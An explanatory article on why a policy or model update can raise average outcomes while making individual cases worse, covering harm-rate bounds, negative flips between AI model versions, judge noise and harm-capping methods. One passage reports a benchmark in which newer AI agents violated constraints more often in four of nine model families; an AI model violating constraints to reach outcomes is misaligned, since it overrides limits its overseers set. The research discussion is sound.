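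Users may also affect each other's outcomes. A driver's journey time with a new navigation app depends on how many other drivers have it, so the driver doesn't have a single outcome "under the new policy". Kallus assumes there are no such effects. According to the blog post about Spiegelman's talk, serious applied researchers now model these spillovers instead of trying to show they don't matter.

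### Better from every state

The policy improvement theorem in reinforcement learning is easy to misread as a guarantee about every case if we confuse two meanings of "state". In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position in a board game, while decision theorists use the word for a complete account of how events turn out.

The value of a state s under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return of an episode that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π after that. Let π be the baseline and π′ the new policy. The theorem is:

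If Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s, then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s.

The condition means that using the new policy for one step and then returning to the baseline is at least as good, on average, as using the baseline throughout. This also holds in whatever state the agent reaches after the first step, so two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one. By the same reasoning three are at least as good as two, and so on, until the agent is following the new policy for the whole episode. (For episodes that never end, the proof also needs later rewards to count for less, so that the distant future has almost no effect on the total.)

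All of this is about averages, which can improve even when most episodes get worse. Suppose a game has one state and one move, the baseline always earns 1 point, and the new policy has a 20% chance of earning 10 points and otherwise earns nothing. The value of the only state rises from 1 to 2, but because the baseline always earns 1 point, we know that 80% of episodes end worse than they would have under it. The new policy doesn't dominate distributionally either, since it earns at least 1 point only 20% of the time.

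Still, a higher expected return from every state is a stronger guarantee than a higher overall mean, because it rules out a policy that helps episodes starting in one state at the expense of those starting in another. If each of the ten users were a separate state, the policy that helps user 1 would not count as an improvement, because the values of the other nine states would fall. Losses can remain only among cases that share a state, so the guarantee means more when states are described in more detail.

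*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. All four are in one state at the first point and in another at the second. Surgery has the higher average outcome in both states, so the policy with the highest expected return operates on everyone twice, for a total of 30 points. But half of these operations turn out worse than medication would have. Operating only the first time lowers the total from 30 to 29 and the harm rate from one-half to one-quarter.

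Li and colleagues measure harm separately at each step, so their harm rate can differ from one based on the total return. A patient who loses one point at the first step and gains three at the second counts as harmed once, even though the patient's total is higher.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial assigns each person to the baseline or the new policy at random. As in the test of two web pages, a large enough trial shows each policy's outcome distribution. But nobody is in both groups, so every row of the table is missing that person's outcome under the other policy.

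The harm rate is usually non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would not determine its exact value. Kallus narrows its possible range with covariates, characteristics that researchers record before the trial, such as age or experience.

Suppose a very large trial gives the same success rates as the earlier example of 700 and 750 correct answers out of 1,000, which on their own allow anywhere from 0 to 250 losses. Now split the users by experience:

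| | Users | Succeed with baseline | Succeed with new policy | Fewest who lose | Most who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 250 | 50 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| Experienced users | 750 | 650 | 600 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 750 | 50 | 200 |

Experienced users have 50 fewer successes with the new policy, so at least 50 of them must have lost a success. At most 150 can have lost one, because only 150 experienced users fail with the new policy. At most 50 beginners can have lost a success, because only 50 succeeded with the baseline. Adding up the groups gives a harm rate between 5% and 20%, compared with between 0% and 25% when the groups are not separated.

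For group x, let μ₀(x) be the success rate under the baseline and μ₁(x) the rate under the new policy. Averaging over the groups, Kallus's limits are

lowest possible harm rate = E[max(0, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x))]

highest possible harm rate = E[min(μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x))]

Kallus proves that the same data can't support a narrower range. The lower limit is above zero only if some group defined by the covariates does worse on average under the new policy. So when each case either succeeds or fails and no such group does worse, the trial data can't prove that the new policy harmed anyone.

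Researchers have to estimate the success rates, and with many covariates their estimates may be poor. They can still get a valid lower limit on the number of users who lost, because in any set of users picked by their covariates, at least as many lost as the net fall in successes. Picking the wrong set gives a weaker limit but not a false one, as long as researchers don't pick the set using the same outcomes they use to measure the fall. Kallus's method therefore uses one part of the data to find the groups that seem to lose and another part to measure their losses.

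The harm rate can be determined exactly only if, in practically every group where the two policies differ, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of them. For example, if all experienced users succeed with the baseline, every failure among them with the new policy is a loss, and we can count the failures. Dawid and Senn derive the same condition and call it "a most unusual state of affairs".

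In one of Kallus's simulations, half of the users succeed under each policy. When the covariates don't predict who succeeds, the harm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. As they become more informative, the range shrinks towards 25%. Until the range reaches 25%, the simulation has no true harm rate to compare it with, because Kallus specified only the two policies' success rates and not how each user's outcomes under the two policies pair up.

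Kallus also applied the method to an experiment in France in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Success meant finding work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private. A policymaker might therefore move everyone to the public service, especially if it was cheaper.

Without covariates, the experimental results were consistent with this move harming nobody. With them, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have found work with private counselling who would not have done so with public counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The limits were still far apart. Across all possible moves between the three programmes, the lower limits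 were at most about 6%, while the upper limits were between roughly 22% and 26%.

The method doesn't show which individuals lost. Kallus suggests looking first at the groups that do worse on average, since their average loss produces the lower limit.

In other trials, the range is too wide to support any conclusion. *Path-specific harm decomposition* looks at Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave low-income families housing vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The average effects on adults were favourable, and the data gave little evidence that moving to a different neighbourhood harmed any of them, but the data couldn't rule out substantial harm.

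### Using what people choose

Pearl and Scott Mueller propose narrowing the range by combining a trial with records of what happens when patients choose their own treatment. For Dawid and Senn's drug, the trial alone is consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0% to 21%. Suppose that in ordinary practice half of the patients choose the drug and 98% of them recover, while 42% of those who decline it recover.

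Out of 1,000 patients, 490 of the 500 who choose the drug would then recover with it. According to the trial, 490 is also the total who would recover if all 1,000 took it, so none of the 500 who decline would recover with the drug. Of those who decline, 210 recover without it. That is also the total who would recover if nobody took it, according to the trial, so none of those who choose the drug would recover without it. Requiring everyone to take the drug would therefore harm exactly 210 patients, or 21%.

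This is far more than we could learn from the trial. But a doctor could make the right decision without mentioning harm, because the drug works for the people who choose it and not for those who decline. Letting patients choose saves 700 out of 1,000, compared with 490 if everyone takes the drug. The useful finding is that the drug has opposite average effects in the two groups, which fits Dawid and Senn's view that doctors should look at the chances of recovery given what they know. They also doubt that the method's assumptions will hold in practice, which in this example are that the patients in the records are like those in the trial and received the treatment they wanted.

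### How much depends on the correlation

For outcomes on a continuous scale, researchers sometimes fill the gap in the data by assuming that the pairs are bivariate normal, as in the earlier comparison of bell curves. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 under both policies and the new policy's mean is 0.5 higher. With a correlation of ρ, the change Y − X has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2 − 2ρ, which gives

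harm rate = Φ(−0.5 / √(2 − 2ρ))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Li and colleagues use a version of this formula that allows the two standard deviations to differ.

| Correlation between a case's two outcomes | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.02% |
| Any pairing at all, normal or not | up to 80% |

As the correlation rises, the harm rate falls slowly at first and then steeply. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the harm rate by only five percentage points, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 divides the rate by about 650. A correlation of 0.9 already seems high, and most people would struggle to say whether 0.9 or 0.99 was more realistic for their patients or users. The trial can't show which is right, because every row of the table is compatible with the same two bell curves.

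Li and colleagues accept that the correlation can't be estimated from data and recommend trying a range of plausible values. That is better than picking one value, but it still assumes that the pairs are bivariate normal. Under that assumption, the harm rate here can't exceed 40%, half the maximum under an arbitrary pairing.

A trial can sometimes show that the effect varies between patients. If a treatment added half a point to each patient's outcome, it would shift the distribution without changing its spread. According to *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a marked difference in spread between the two groups may therefore indicate that the effect varies. If the new policy's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the harm rate in the bivariate normal model would be 16% even with a correlation of 1. But an equal spread is not evidence that everyone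 gains, because it is compatible with every harm rate in the table.

### A patient and a stranger

Demidenko mistakenly treats the D-value as the proportion of patients who get worse, which amounts to using the second row of that table without saying so. The 2016 article in *The American Statistician* recommended the D-value for personalised medicine, in which a doctor wants to know what a treatment will do for a particular patient. Greenland and colleagues report that the article became one of the journal's most downloaded over the next two years.

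The mistake comes down to one subscript. With higher outcomes being better, and i and j standing for two different patients, the two quantities are

chance of doing worse than a stranger = P(Yᵢ < Xⱼ)

harm rate = P(Yᵢ < Xᵢ)

A trial can estimate the first because trials always compare different people. For the two bell curves above, this probability is 36% whatever the correlation. A doctor who mistook it for the harm rate would tell patients they had a 64% chance of benefiting from the new treatment, when their real chance could be almost 100% or as low as 20%.

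Greenland and colleagues suggest one reason why people keep making this mistake. The outcomes we observe in a trial come from different patients and are independent, so it is easy to wrongly assume that a single patient's two outcomes are independent too. Comparing only patients of the same age, sex and medical history comes closer to comparing one patient's two outcomes, but Greenland and colleagues expect those two outcomes to remain highly correlated even within such groups. The chance of doing worse than a similar stranger could therefore still be far from the harm rate.

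They point to a related error in textbooks and in legal and policy documents. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 10 in every 1,000 who are not exposed. From these rates alone, the probability that the chemical caused a given exposed person's illness can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The error is to conclude that it is 50% because the excess is 10 of the 20 cases. The 10 people who would have fallen ill without exposure need not be among the 20 who fall ill with it. The chemical may have protected those 10 and made 20 others ill, in which case it caused all 20 illnesses.

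Counting "responders" causes a similar problem. In some trials of Alzheimer's treatments, researchers label patients as responders if their scores pass a threshold, and compare the share of responders in each group. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* objects that a drug with a trivial effect can push patients who were already close to the threshold past it. The extra responders would then look as if the drug had helped them a great deal, when everyone had gained the same tiny amount.

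If a treatment's effects wear off and the patient's condition is otherwise stable, researchers can give the same patient both treatments in turn. One switch isn't enough, because patients have better and worse weeks on any treatment. Switching repeatedly in random order can separate the treatment's effect from this variation and show whether a particular patient usually does worse on one treatment than on the other. It still can't show how that patient's bad week would have gone on the other treatment, because researchers can't rerun a week the way a developer can run old and new software on the same input.

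## What paired measurements of AI updates have found

Developers can run the old and new versions of an AI system on the same inputs, so AI updates are an unusually good way to test how many cases get worse when the overall distribution of outcomes improves. When answers are either right or wrong, any rise in accuracy means the new distribution dominates the old one. The new version can still give wrong answers to some inputs that the old version got right, and these changes are called negative flips.

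Studies usually report negative flips as a share of the old version's successes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this the negative flip rate. The harm rate is the same flips as a share of all cases, so it is lower. If the old version gets 40% of questions right and the new one gets a quarter of those wrong, the negative flip rate is 25% and the harm rate is 10%.

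### Replacing a search tool

Many AI systems use a search component called a retriever to look up documents before they answer. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) measured what happens when a newer retriever replaces BM25, an older formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The replacements were BGE and E5, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, and SPLADE, which uses a neural network to decide which words matter.

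The test used 3,452 queries from Natural Questions, 7,405 from HotpotQA and 648 from FiQA, a set of financial questions. A retriever succeeds on a query if at least one passage labelled as relevant appears among its top results. Irankhah and Arif counted successes in the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 results, which gave 45 comparisons in all. Here are the counts for E5 on Natural Questions, using the top 10:

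| | E5 succeeds | E5 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 succeeds | 1,537 | 63 | 1,600 |
| BM25 fails | 1,422 | 430 | 1,852 |
| Total | 2,959 | 493 | 3,452 |

The totals alone allow anywhere from 0 to 493 negative flips. If the two retrievers' successes were independent, there would be about 228. The actual number is 63, much closer to the minimum than the maximum. That is 3.9% of BM25's successes and 1.8% of all queries. E5's training data included Natural Questions, which may have reduced its negative flips, but BGE and SPLADE also had fewer than 100 each.

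BGE alone broke 60 queries, E5 alone broke 26, and both broke another 37, so a developer's choice between them partly determines which users get worse results.

In all 45 comparisons, the new retriever succeeded on more queries than BM25 but failed on some where BM25 had succeeded. The share of BM25's successes lost, or negative flip rate, was highest when only the top result counted, ranging from 8.6% to 37.5%. The highest rate came from BGE on Natural Questions, which lost 194 of BM25's 517 successes while raising the total to 1,225. The rate is lower for longer lists of results, but it then describes a different group of queries, since BM25 succeeds on 2,347 Natural Questions queries when 50 results count.

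Even when Irankhah and Arif only slightly changed one of BM25's numerical settings, it lost 20 or 23 of its 1,600 successes, depending on the setting. The three replacements for BM25 lost between 63 and 97.

The number of flips also depends on what counts as success. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. The replacements lose only 1.9–2.4% of BM25's successes if success means finding one relevant passage in the top 10, but 12.3–17.3% if it means finding all the relevant passages.

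Users care about the final answer, so Irankhah and Arif gave the HotpotQA passages to a small language model and checked its answers. Of the 143 queries that BGE had broken, the model answered only 24 correctly using BM25's passages, and it got all 24 wrong using BGE's. They also sampled 143 of the 6,341 queries on which both retrievers had succeeded, and the model's answer went from right to wrong on 9 of them. If that sample is typical, about 400 answers became wrong without any negative flip in retrieval. The same calculation gives only about 80 for E5, and both estimates are extrapolated from a handful of queries. Still, counting flips in one component may miss most of the losses that users would notice.

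### One answer per question

Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small language models with publicly available weights, looking for warning signs that would let a developer send risky questions back to the old version. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the new versions got 24.7–29.3% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly wrong, although accuracy rose in four of the five updates. For example, Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Its successor, Qwen 3, missed 365 of those but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed, so accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points.

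If the two models' successes had been independent, Qwen 3 would have lost about 700. The update produced about half that many flips, whereas the E5 update produced just over a quarter of the number expected under independence. In the most extreme case, a Mistral model lost 248 of its 449 correct answers to mathematics problems after an update, while its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Sheng and Lu used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes the flips repeatable, but they may not match what users see when a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an update lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49%. Greedy decoding counts this as a negative flip, though users who get random samples would see wrong answers only slightly more often. If the probability instead falls from 95% to 55%, greedy decoding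 shows no change, but those users get nine times as many wrong answers.

### Separating a decline from bad luck

A single negative flip may be due to chance. If both versions get a question right half of the time, one run of each will show a negative flip 25% of the time. With 50 runs of each, their observed success rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more only about 6% of the time. A real fall from 90% to 50% would be easy to detect with that many runs.

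Repeated runs measure each version's chance of success on each question. They don't pair individual runs, so the two versions don't need the same random draws.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used this approach on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and collected 135,000 answers in total. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

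A question counted as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions tested. The adjustment aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the questions flagged.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
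| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
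| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both reliable gains and reliable losses. Accuracy rose in six of the nine rows, and in those six, performance got reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions.

To check that these changes were not noise, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each question, split them at random into two groups of 50 and repeated the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each row of the table. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as changed.

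The shares probably leave out some smaller declines, because 7.6% to 24.7% of the questions in each row were inconclusive. But they are higher than we should expect on an ordinary workload, since Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried were like that.

They also checked how well a single run would have done by drawing one answer at random for each question and model. Across the nine rows, this produced 175 negative flips. Only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse, while 26 were on questions whose success rate had barely changed, 54 on inconclusive ones, and 8 on questions that had reliably improved. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable declines.

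Fewer questions can get worse over two successive updates than in either update alone. On Omni-MATH, 6% of questions got worse in the first update and 15% in the second, but only 5% were worse after both updates than before the first. Some of the second update's losses only cancelled gains from the first, so a developer who skipped GPT-5.5, the intermediate model, would have seen fewer losses.

Some of the declines are only in formatting. IFBench has a strict score and a loose score that ignores certain formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A person reading the answers might not mind, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. The same update can therefore have a different harm rate for different users.

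### Ten runs instead of fifty

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the Reliable Change Index to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, running each model ten times per question. The index comes from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. It is the change in score divided by the standard error of the difference, and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change.

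From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. By this method, 306 questions (15.3%) got reliably better and 254 (12.7%) got reliably worse. On half of the changed questions, the share of correct answers changed by at least 90 percentage points. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, with 11.0% of questions better and 10.3% worse. (Elsewhere, the paper gives different Llama counts of 321 better and 270 worse, or 16.1% and 13.5%.) More questions got worse than better in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

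The method is too lenient for questions of middling difficulty. It uses one standard error for all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or wrong, where there is almost no noise. As a result, a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half of the time, a difference at least that large will appear by chance in about half of all comparisons. A difference of at least four answers in ten would appear by chance about 12% of the time on such a question, and 84% of the questions counted as changed for Qwen and 71% for Llama moved by at least that much.

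Cacioli also ran a shuffling test, which Qwen's 254 declines did not pass because the 95th percentile of the shuffled results was 299. This doesn't mean that the declines were noise. The 95th percentile would be almost exactly 299 if each of the 560 changes were equally likely to go either way, so the test seems to have swapped each question's ten runs as a block. A question that went from ten right answers to one would still count as changed after such a swap. The test can be used to check whether changes in one direction are unusually common, but testing for noise requires shuffling the individual runs, as Xu and Wu did.

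Cacioli's comparison of the ten-run measure with single greedy answers for Llama is consistent with the OpenAI results. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed by the ten-run measure, 179 showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 that changed in the single answers, 83 had not reliably changed by the ten-run measure.

### Training for a safer distribution

Newer models don't always do better on safety tests, even in aggregate. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four.

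Chittepu and colleagues tried to produce a safer distribution directly, with a training method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. They started from a small language model that already followed instructions, which served as the reference. A second model, the cost model, scored how harmful each response was. RAD pools these costs over all prompts and responses, sorts them for the new model and for the reference, and compares the two lists at each position. It then trains the new model to be helpful while meeting a constraint on cost. With Q(p) as the cost at position p, from least to most harmful, the basic version is

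∫₀¹ max(0, Q_reference(p) − Q_new(p)) dp ≥ κ

The left side adds up the improvements at every position where the new model has a lower cost. Positions where it has a higher cost count as zero, so they don't reduce the total. The constraint requires this total to be at least κ, and Chittepu and colleagues used κ = 10.

A model can meet the floor without dominating the reference model. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while half of the new model's responses have a cost of −20 and the other half a cost of 100. The improvements add up to 20 × 0.5 = 10, which meets the floor, but half of the responses are far more harmful and the average cost has risen to 40. Dominance requires the corresponding total of *increases* in cost to be zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the increases typically approach zero as training converges. However, their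 main comparison subtracts the increases from the improvements. This gives the fall in average cost, which can't show whether any increases remain.

RAD's responses were still much safer in aggregate. According to the cost model, 55% of the reference model's responses were safe, compared with 88–97% for seven versions of RAD that gave different weights to different parts of the cost distribution. If we score responses only as safe or unsafe, each version's outcome distribution dominates the reference model's, and at most 3–12% of prompts, depending on the version, can have gone from a safe response to an unsafe one. But the same cost model guided the training, so it may overstate the improvement.

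A second test used prompts from HarmBench, which are designed to elicit harmful responses. This time the judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared two models' responses to the same prompt. It rated the RAD response less harmful on 67–77% of prompts and the reference model's response less harmful on 11–25%, with ties on the rest. The basic version of RAD, which weights all positions equally, had the most losses, at 25%. An older method that constrains only the average cost lost to the reference on 11.5%. So constraining the whole distribution did not reduce case-by-case losses compared with constraining only the average.

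A model can lose a comparison in this test without giving an unsafe response. The judge may have compared two refusals and found one slightly worse, or it may have been wrong. If a judge picks the wrong response in one comparison out of ten, a model that is better on every prompt will appear to lose 10% of the time.

### False flips

Random errors are a bigger problem for counting flips than for measuring accuracy. Suppose an update changes nothing, but a judge independently mislabels 5% of answers. In about 4.75% of cases (5% × 95%), the judge would mislabel only one version's answer in a way that looks like a loss, and in another 4.75% the error would look like a gain. These cancel out in the average, so the measured accuracy stays about the same, but the measured harm rate is 4.75% when the true rate is zero.

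Automated safety judges can be much less accurate than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks several of them against human labels. On plain harmful requests, a judge designed for HarmBench correctly judged 45% of the responses from one Llama model and 58% of those from a Gemma model. The RAD test used a different judge, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many of RAD's losses were mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that disagreement between judges varies with the type of harm and the aspect of safety they are assessing. Judge error may therefore make some kinds of case look more unstable than others.

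A model's own randomness adds more false flips. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 runs, even though no model had been updated. For Llama 3.1, a single response matched the label based on all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

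Part of this instability came from the judge. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses both labelled. At a temperature of zero, where a model should give nearly the same response every time, 81 requests still got different labels for one of the Qwen models. Larsen traced at least nine of these to the judge alone.

Updating the judge can create false flips too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, compared language models' grades with human grades of how relevant passages were to search queries. On one set of queries, with the same instructions, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6%. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 improved agreement overall, but the newer model misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older one had graded correctly. If a developer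 grades the old system with the old judge and the new system with the new judge, some of the negative flips will come from the change of judge.

Yu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. The average was stable, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. A more direct check is to run the old version twice, with fresh randomness and the same judge, and count the apparent negative flips between the two runs, which must all be false because nothing was updated. If an update produces no more flips than this, the paired results give no evidence that it made any particular case worse.

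## Ways to limit case-by-case losses and what they cost

For some problems, a new policy can improve the average and provably leave no case worse off. Web servers, for example, often have several requests, or jobs, to handle at once. A common policy is processor sharing, which splits the server's speed equally among the jobs. Friedman and Henderson (2003), in *Fairness and efficiency in web server protocols*, proposed a rule that finishes every job no later than processor sharing would, no matter which jobs arrive or when.

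The rule does one job at a time, in the order they would have finished under equal sharing. Suppose two jobs arrive together, one needing the whole server for 1 second and the other for 2. Under equal sharing, each runs at half speed, so the shorter job finishes after 2 seconds. The longer job is half done by then, has the server to itself for its last second, and finishes after 3 seconds. Under the new rule, the shorter job finishes after 1 second and the longer one still finishes after 3.

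Another well-known policy always runs the job with the least work left. It reduces the average wait even more, but it can delay large jobs. Here are the finish times if a third job arrives after one second:

| Job | Size | Arrives at | Equal sharing | Least work left first | Friedman and Henderson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.8 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
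| Average | | | 3.93 | 2.87 | 2.93 |

Running the job with the least work left puts C ahead of A, so A finishes 0.3 seconds later than it would have under sharing. Friedman and Henderson's rule avoids this delay, and the average job finishes only 0.07 seconds later than when the job with the least work left runs first. The difference matters more when small jobs keep arriving, because running them first can make a large job wait indefinitely. Friedman and Henderson (2002), in *SAP*, described a "starvation avoidance protocol" with the same guarantee for every job.

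The guarantee can be proved by grouping any chosen job with all the jobs that would finish before it under sharing. The server never works on a job outside this group while one inside it is waiting, so at every moment it has done at least as much of the group's work as it would have done under sharing. The new rule therefore finishes the whole group, including the chosen job, no later than sharing would.

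This is possible because only the finish time matters. A half-finished job is useless to its user, so postponing the large job doesn't harm that user. If users could watch a page load bit by bit, the user with the large job would see nothing during the first second and would be worse off. The server also needs the size of each job to calculate what would have happened to the same jobs under the baseline. Doctors and chatbot developers rarely have that information about their cases.

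### Capping the harm rate

When nobody can work out each case's outcome under the baseline, a policymaker can still cap the share of cases that lose. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, show how to do this when each outcome is a success or a failure. They use data from a randomised trial to decide which new people should get a treatment, while everyone else stays on the baseline. The policymaker picks a limit α, and the method guarantees that

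P(a new person does worse under the rule than under the baseline) ≤ α

A useless policy also meets this condition. If we treat only a random share α of people, the harm rate can't exceed α, even if the treatment harms everyone who receives it. A good method has to produce much more benefit than this policy under the same limit.

Jin and Egami can't tell from the trial whom the treatment harmed, so they use a proxy label. They flag everyone who got the treatment and failed, and everyone who didn't get it and succeeded. Anyone the treatment would harm fails with it and succeeds without it, so they are flagged whichever group they were in. Many other people are flagged too, which makes the method cautious.

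To reduce the number of false flags, Jin and Egami use only one of the two trial groups for each kind of person. If we expect 90% of some kind of people to succeed with the treatment and 60% without it, the method would flag about 10% of those who got the treatment and 60% of those who didn't, so it is better to use the treated group. If the predictions are accurate, the share of people flagged then equals Kallus's upper limit on the harm rate for that kind of person.

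Next, everyone gets a score, which is their predicted gain in success rate divided by this upper limit. The predictions come from a separate part of the trial data. For each new person, we calculate

p = (1 + number of flagged trial participants who score at least as high) / (1 + number of trial participants used)

and give them the treatment if p ≤ α and their predicted gain is positive.

Suppose we use 999 trial participants and set α at 2.5%. The new person then gets the treatment only if at most 24 flagged participants score at least as high. Together with the new person, that makes 1,000 people. At most 25 of them can be people whom the treatment would harm and whose score is matched or exceeded by no more than 24 others it would harm. The new person is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that they are one of those 25 is at most 2.5%.

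The limit holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, although the treatment may then go to the wrong people and bring less benefit. The argument requires that the new person come from the same population as the trial participants, and that researchers know the probabilities with which the trial assigned people to groups. Without a randomised trial, researchers have to estimate those probabilities, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

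Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which a chatbot either tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed or discussed something neutral with them. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards, so the persuasive conversation harmed anyone who would have scored below 50 only after the neutral one. The table shows estimates for 667 participants whose data were not used to build the rule, and its harm rates are estimated upper limits.

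| Who gets the persuasive chatbot | Number of people | Harm rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| People chosen by the method, with α = 2.5% | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |

The method gets most of the benefit of treating everyone, and far more than the useless policy. If the estimates are right, withholding the chatbot from 62 people to meet the cap spares at most about 10 of them a loss but reduces the total number of successes by about 13. The 13 is gains minus losses, so the chatbot would have changed the minds of about 13 to 23 of the 62. A policymaker who thinks that causing a failure is no worse than missing a success should therefore treat everyone. The estimated harm rates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the evidence that the rule meets the limit comes mainly from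 the proof.

The limit applies to the whole population, including people who never get the treatment. If a rule treats only 5% of people, it can harm half of those it treats and still meet a 2.5% limit.

### Whom to move first

If moving everyone to a better treatment would break the cap, someone has to go first. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, work out the best order. Under their baseline, different patients may already be on different treatments. The policymaker sets a harm budget that must hold even under the worst possible pairing of old and new outcomes. Each group of patients on a given treatment then gets a priority score:

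priority = average gain from moving to the group's best treatment / largest possible harm from the move

The policymaker moves the groups with the highest scores first and stops when the budget runs out. Here is one of their invented examples:

| Patients | Success rate now | Success rate with best treatment | Gain (points) | Highest possible harm rate | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, on treatment A | 15% | 65% | 50 | 15% | 3.3 |
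| Group 1, on treatment C | 20% | 65% | 45 | 20% | 2.25 |
| Group 2, on treatment A | 55% | 95% | 40 | 5% | 8 |
| Group 2, on treatment B | 65% | 95% | 30 | 5% | 6 |

Suppose there are 100 patients in each row and the change is allowed to harm at most 15 people. If we start with the largest average gain, moving the first row uses the whole budget and produces 50 extra successes. If we go by priority, we move all of group 2 first, which produces 70 extra successes and harms at most 10 people. We can then move a third of the first row with the remaining budget, for a total of about 87 extra successes.

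Every patient who moves in this example goes straight to the best treatment for their group. Scauda and colleagues prove that this is optimal for common measures of harm if, within the group, the best treatment's outcome distribution dominates that of every other treatment. This condition always holds when the only outcomes are success and failure. Without dominance, a treatment with a lower average outcome can be the better choice.

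For example, suppose the current treatment gives 70% of patients a score of 0 and 30% a score of 2. A second treatment gives everyone a 1, and a third gives 40% of patients a 0 and 60% a 2. The third has the highest mean, 1.2, but it doesn't dominate the second, which gives no one a 0. If the average loss per patient must not exceed 0.3 points, we can move everyone to the second treatment and raise the mean from 0.6 to 1. Moving everyone to the third treatment could cause an average loss of 0.6, so we can move only half of the patients, which raises the mean to 0.9.

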